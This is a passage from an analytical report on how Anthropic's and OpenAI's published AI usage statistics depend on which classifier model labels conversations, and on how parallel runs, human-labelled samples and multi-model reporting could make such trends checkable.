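### Personal use and delegation

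Both companies have reported growing personal use, but they define it differently. OpenAI divides messages into work and non-work, and its prompt defines work as employment, so most schoolwork should count as non-work. Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use. Combining the two gives a non-work share of Claude conversations of 54% in November 2025 and 55% in February 2026. The 7-point rise in personal use that Anthropic reported almost disappears because coursework fell by about the same amount. Claude's data therefore don't confirm the ChatGPT trend, although three months may be too short to show it.

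Non-work use seems to make up a larger share of ChatGPT use than of Claude use. ChatGPT's share was already 73% in June 2025. Differences in the classifiers' prompts and models could explain some of the gap of nearly 20 points, but probably not all of it, since both companies found that their classifiers usually distinguished work from other uses.

OpenAI's "Doing" category and Anthropic's "automation" category can't be converted into each other. A request to proofread an essay is Doing in OpenAI's scheme, because ChatGPT produces the corrections, but validation in Anthropic's, which counts as augmentation. A request for a quick fact is Asking in OpenAI's scheme, but could be classified as directive in Anthropic's, which counts as automation, if the person takes the answer and leaves. A fall in Doing on ChatGPT therefore isn't evidence that people delegate less, or evidence for or against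 a rise in automation on Claude.

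## Could an outsider check these trends, and what would make them checkable?

An outsider can check most of what Anthropic and OpenAI calculate from their conversation labels, but not the labels themselves. The released tables are enough to compare two samples using the same total or the same occupational codes. Only the companies can relabel their users' conversations, and unless they do, nobody can tell how much of the November 2025 fall in automation was real. They could publish the result without exposing anyone's conversation, and the relabeling needn't cost much.

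### What the companies released and what they kept

Anthropic releases counts and percentages for tasks, collaboration modes and places, and has released them for the primitives since January 2026. It lets anyone reuse the data with attribution and releases its code under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI releases monthly shares by topic, intent and work use. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also lets anyone share and adapt these data. Outsiders can read Anthropic's original prompt for the collaboration modes, its prompts for the primitives, and four of OpenAI's five 2025 prompts.

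Neither company releases individual conversations or their labels. Appel and colleagues published only one number from Anthropic's August 2025 rerun, the 45% for automation. The same run must have produced a share for each of the five modes and for "None". From those six numbers, an outsider could tell how much of the rise in directive use remained with the older model, and whether augmentation was still ahead.

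OpenAI has also made a change without publishing the size of its effect. It says in *Download data and methodology*, the page that accompanied the first Signals release, that it now samples messages directly, whereas the 2025 study took one message from each sampled conversation. Long conversations therefore count for more in Signals than they did in the study, a point OpenAI's other descriptions leave unclear. OpenAI says only that the change led to "some variations in reported shares".

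An outsider can estimate how much the new sampling changed the results, because Signals and the 2025 study both cover July 2024 to June 2025 and OpenAI used the same prompts and model for both. If the study put work at 27% in a month for which Signals gives 30% (an invented figure), the new sampling would account for most of the 3-point gap. The rest would come from the noise that OpenAI adds for privacy and any small differences in who was eligible.

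### Which checks an outsider can repeat

| Check | Can an outsider do it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Put all the automation figures on the same total | Yes | Released mode shares |
| Merge near-duplicate coding tasks and compare again | Yes | Released task shares |
| Apply the 2010 and 2019 occupational codes to one sample | Yes | Task shares and both sets of codes |
| Measure the effect of OpenAI's new sampling | Yes | Months that Signals and the 2025 study share |
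| Compare job coverage one sample at a time | Partly | Task shares, though the classifier still differs |
| See how two Claude models sort the same chats | Partly | Published prompts, public chats, access to both models |
| Measure the classifier effect on the November 2025 sample | No | The November conversations |
| Remove Claude Code from the API figures | No | Labels linked to the product that sent each request |
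| Test whether ChatGPT labels became less accurate | No | Conversations, or user ratings by month |
| Measure the effect of deleted ChatGPT messages | No | Deletion records |

An outsider could best approximate a company rerun by giving two Claude models the collaboration prompt that Handa and colleagues printed, along with conversations from the public WildChat collection. This would show which kinds of conversation the models classify differently. For example, if Sonnet 4 labeled a conversation with a draft and one revision "directive" and Sonnet 4.5 labeled it "task iteration", part of the November reversal would look like a classifier effect.

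The experiment wouldn't show how large that effect is on Claude.ai, which depends on how often the two models would disagree about conversations there. Most WildChat conversations have a single turn, so they contain few of the repeated revisions on which the models are likely to disagree. The experiment is also possible only while Anthropic still offers both models.

Anthropic has reported some direct evidence that results from WildChat don't carry over to Claude traffic. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude use. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat leaning toward casual and creative use. OpenAI validated its classifiers on WildChat alone,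 so the same problem could affect its accuracy figures, although ChatGPT's traffic may resemble WildChat more than Claude's does.

### What the outside researchers could do

The three groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, using Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio. They received tallies and descriptions of clusters, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

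According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company had no say in the groups' conclusions, though it could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. It also chose partners it already knew, and its staff made the final decision on which outputs to share. They withheld or edited less than 5% of the clusters in each study, except for one Oxford question, whose results they removed entirely because they suspected its wording had misled Claude.

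That removal shows how much a prompt matters. The researchers couldn't have confirmed the fault, because nobody was allowed to read the conversations, and Anthropic admits that such errors are "hard to catch". It also warns that the original Clio's accuracy figures apply to questions about a conversation's topic, not to questions that require Claude to judge how it behaved or how the user felt. The question about collaboration modes requires the same kind of judgement.

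METR's study avoids one weakness of the Economic Index. Its sample of Claude Code conversations spans the release of a new Claude model, so METR can compare use before and after it within a single run. The assistant changes partway through the sample, but the questions asked about the conversations and the model answering them presumably stay the same.

A similar study could test a change of prompt. All the questions in a run apply to the same conversations, so a researcher could include the collaboration question twice, once in the February 2025 wording and once in the latest. The two tallies would show whether the boundary between feedback loop and task iteration had moved. To test a change of model, Anthropic would have to run the question with both models on one sample, which the pilot didn't do.

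The pilot would be hard to scale up. Anthropic found it slow and resource-intensive, largely because of the legal and privacy reviews and the manual check of every cluster. Anthropic could answer routine questions about its own method more quickly by publishing the answers in each report.

### How far the privacy reasons reach

Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results of a parallel run. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, and removing names from the conversations doesn't always hide who they are.

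A parallel run of the collaboration modes produces a table with six rows for the old labels and six columns for the new ones, counting "None". One cell might show that 31,000 of a million conversations were labelled directive under the old method and task iteration under the new one. That number would not reveal what any of those people had asked. Anthropic's own privacy rules support publishing it. Under those rules, it is a harm to link a person to their use of Claude or to disclose facts about a small group or an organisation, but not to disclose patterns among large numbers of anonymous users.

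Anthropic argues that combining several studies wouldn't help anyone identify a user, because each study draws a different sample, but says it would reconsider if it ran multiple studies on one sample. A parallel run raises this concern because it sorts one sample twice. The risk comes from detailed outputs, such as two sets of descriptions of rare requests from a small country. Anthropic could publish the worldwide totals and apply its usual minimum counts to more detailed results.

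Anthropic has already released material far more revealing than a table of 36 totals would be. Before publishing the pilot's cluster descriptions, it gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The specialists identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

Privacy does limit other checks. A company has to keep the text for longer if it wants to sort an old sample with a new model, and it would need users' consent to release hand-labelled conversations. Some other missing figures are more likely to be commercial secrets. Publishing Claude Code's share of API traffic would reveal nothing about any individual, but competitors would like to know it.

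### What happened to the footnotes

Anthropic disclosed its changes of classifying model mainly in footnotes, and summaries of the reports left them out, starting with Anthropic's own. On the web page introducing the January 2026 report, Anthropic gives the automation and augmentation shares for all four samples from January to November 2025, and still sees "a slow rise in automation's share". Neither the page nor its footnotes mention that four different models produced those figures.

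Reporters were no more likely to notice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* covers the February 2026 sample and repeats the changes in personal use, task wages and augmentation without mentioning the classifying model. Anthropic's main text didn't name the model, so even a reporter who read it carefully would have had no warning to pass on. PPC Land did point to classification when it reported the fall in API automation.

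Reuse of the data creates the same problem. Poleg charts the automation share from release to release and cautions readers not to generalise from Claude users to all workers. A reader could accept that caution about the sample and still misread the trend. *aieconindex* (Coverdale, 2026) is an R package that downloads the releases and compares any two of them, returning the difference and the percentage change for each matching entry. Its description doesn't mention that the classifying model changes between releases, so a user could calculate the 8-point rise in automation and see no reason to doubt it.

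Anthropic could prevent much of this by adding a column to its data files that gives the classifying model and the prompt's version number. The software could then warn anyone who subtracted one release from another. On the dataset's front page, Anthropic names no model for the first release, and for later ones it doesn't always make clear whether the model it names classified the conversations or took part in them.

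For the August sample, Anthropic disclosed in the footnote that the model had changed and roughly how much it mattered. That was adequate for a careful reader, but a headline about automation overtaking augmentation still needed the warning beside it. The November disclosure was inadequate because Anthropic gave no figure for the effect of the new model.

### Does research that uses the data depend on the trend?

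Anthropic cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen as an example of outside research that uses its distinction between automation and augmentation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they used US payroll records to show that employment had declined for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They then used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly automate tasks with Claude from those where they mostly augment their work, and found that the decline among young workers was concentrated in the first group.

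The paper takes its trend from payroll records and uses Anthropic's data only to rank occupations. It first circulated in August 2025, before Anthropic reported that automation had overtaken augmentation, so its finding can't depend on that shift. If a new classifier raised every occupation's automation share by 4 percentage points, the ranking wouldn't change.

A new classifier could still affect the result if it changed the automation share more for some occupations than for others. In March 2025, task iteration made up about 58% of conversations matched to copywriters and editors. Suppose a new model labelled one in five of those task iteration conversations as feedback loop. Automation would rise by about 12 points for copywriters and editors, but by only 4 points in a hypothetical occupation where task iteration made up 20%. The two occupations could then change places in the ranking.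 Researchers can test for this by repeating their analysis with the mode shares from several releases. If the result holds with labels from four different models, it probably doesn't depend on the choice of classifier.

Anthropic says the strongest validation of its primitives will come from how well they capture variation in labour-market outcomes. Capturing that variation would support using the data to compare occupations, but it wouldn't validate a trend, because a measure can rank occupations correctly in every release and still shift by 4 points each time the model changes.

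### How official statisticians handle a new method

Government statisticians have long dealt with this problem. In January 1994, the United States introduced a redesigned questionnaire for the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. From July 1992 to December 1993, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau had tested the new questionnaire on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month while the main survey kept using the old one. The comparison suggested that the new method would raise the measured unemployment rate by about half a percentage point.

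That estimate turned out to be too high. After the switch, the agencies gave the old questionnaire to the separate sample for several months. Polivka and Miller (1998) used the extra data in *The CPS after the Redesign* and concluded that the new method had much less effect on the overall rate than first estimated. Much of the original gap apparently came from the separate sample, so a parallel survey can mislead when different people answer each version.

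AI companies have an easier task. The agencies needed two groups because answering one questionnaire may change how a household answers the next. An AI company can run both classifiers on the same conversations, as long as neither is given the other's labels. Any difference in the totals then comes from the classifiers.

A more recent example is from November 2025, when the Census Bureau broadened its question about whether firms use AI. The old question asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and the new one covers any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only for advertising would have answered no to the first and yes to the second. About 10% of firms reported using AI under the old wording and about 18% under the new. A chart that joined the two sets of figures would make it look as if adoption had almost doubled within weeks. Anyone can find the reason by reading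 the two questions, but a change of classifying model leaves the published category names the same.

### A parallel run at every change

The simplest remedy is for a company to sort part of each new sample with the previous classifier as well. Suppose Anthropic had done this in November 2025, and Sonnet 4 had labelled 48% of the conversations automation where Sonnet 4.5 labelled 45%. Three points of the 4-point fall would then have come from the new model and one point from a change in use. (The 48% is invented.)

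The two models could be compared on a random sample of 20,000 conversations, which is 2% of Anthropic's usual sample. Only the conversations they label differently add to the uncertainty. If their automation labels differ in 10% of conversations, the sample would measure the difference between their overall automation rates to within about 0.4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 20,000)). Results for single occupations would need more conversations, and a company would have to keep the old model running until the new report was finished.

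One run measures the effect only on the newer sample. To check the older sample, the company would have to keep some of that sample's text until the next report, which for Anthropic has usually been a few months later. This would be a much smaller privacy risk than keeping a two-year archive.

A company could also keep a fixed reference set, perhaps 5,000 conversations from users who agreed to donate them, and have every new classifier label it. The company would save each model's labels, so a model released in 2027 could be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet even after Anthropic had retired the older model. The set would slowly become outdated, since conversations collected in early 2025 would contain few of the long sessions now common in Claude Code and Cowork. When the company replaced the set, the current classifier would have to label both the old and new sets so that results from before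 and after the change could be compared.

### Correcting the share with human labels

A parallel run measures how two classifiers differ, but it can't show which is closer to the truth. Human labels can help with that. The formula for the observed share in the first section can be solved for the true share:

true share = (observed share − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

The invented new classifier in that section caught 90% of automated conversations (*t*) and wrongly added 16% of the others (*f*), and it reported 45.6% automation. The correction gives

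(45.6 − 16) ÷ (90 − 16) = 29.6 ÷ 74 = 40%

which is the share the example started with. In practice, a company would have to estimate *t* and *f* by having people read a sample, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected share. The table assumes that 40% of the hand-labelled conversations are automated. For the last column, it also assumes that each report has its own classifier and its own set of labels.

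| Hand-labelled conversations per report | Margin for one corrected share | Margin for the change between two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±7.4 points | ±10.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points | ±1.8 points |

The 150 conversations that Handa and colleagues checked would therefore be far too few to correct a 4-point change. Five thousand would be enough, and checking them at three minutes each would take one person 250 hours.

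Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, uses the same labels more directly. It adjusts the model's share in the full sample by the gap between human and model labels in the small one. Suppose the model labels 45.6% of a million conversations as automation. In a random 1,000 of them, the model labels 46.0% as automation and human readers label 40.5%. The gap is 5.5 points, so the adjusted share is 40.1%. Its margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 points from the thousand human labels alone.

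Both methods need people to read a representative sample of conversations, which neither company's researchers have been able to do. Paying randomly selected users to donate their conversations would help, though those with private conversations would probably decline more often.

The human labels also need a written rule for how many revisions count as collaboration, to settle borderline cases such as the nursery owner's email. If one reader labels all such cases, the correction will move the published share toward that reader's opinion. A written rule would help more with these cases than hiring extra readers.

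### Showing the result under several models

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often the choice of model changes a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Judged against the results from human labels, labels from leading models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and labels from small models for about half. Wrong conclusions were less likely when the real difference was larger. A researcher who tried a few models and rewordings of a prompt could make almost any result look statistically significant, and could do so unintentionally by stopping at the first version that seemed to work.

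Baumann and colleagues also found that common statistical corrections did little to reduce the overall risk, because avoiding false findings meant missing more real ones. This suggests that neither a fixed classifier nor the formula above is a complete solution. Their results don't mean that a third of the trends in the usage reports are wrong, because their tasks were different and many used much smaller samples.

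Anthropic and OpenAI could report their headline figures using more than one model as the classifier. For August 2025, Anthropic could have reported automation at 45% to 49%, depending on the classifier, and readers would have seen that a 2-point lead over augmentation was too small to rely on. Each extra model would have to classify a sample of conversations again. Models from one company may also share the same mistakes, so the range could be too narrow. Adding a model from another developer would be a tougher test, and if its weights were public, Anthropic or OpenAI could run it on their own servers without sending conversations outside the company.
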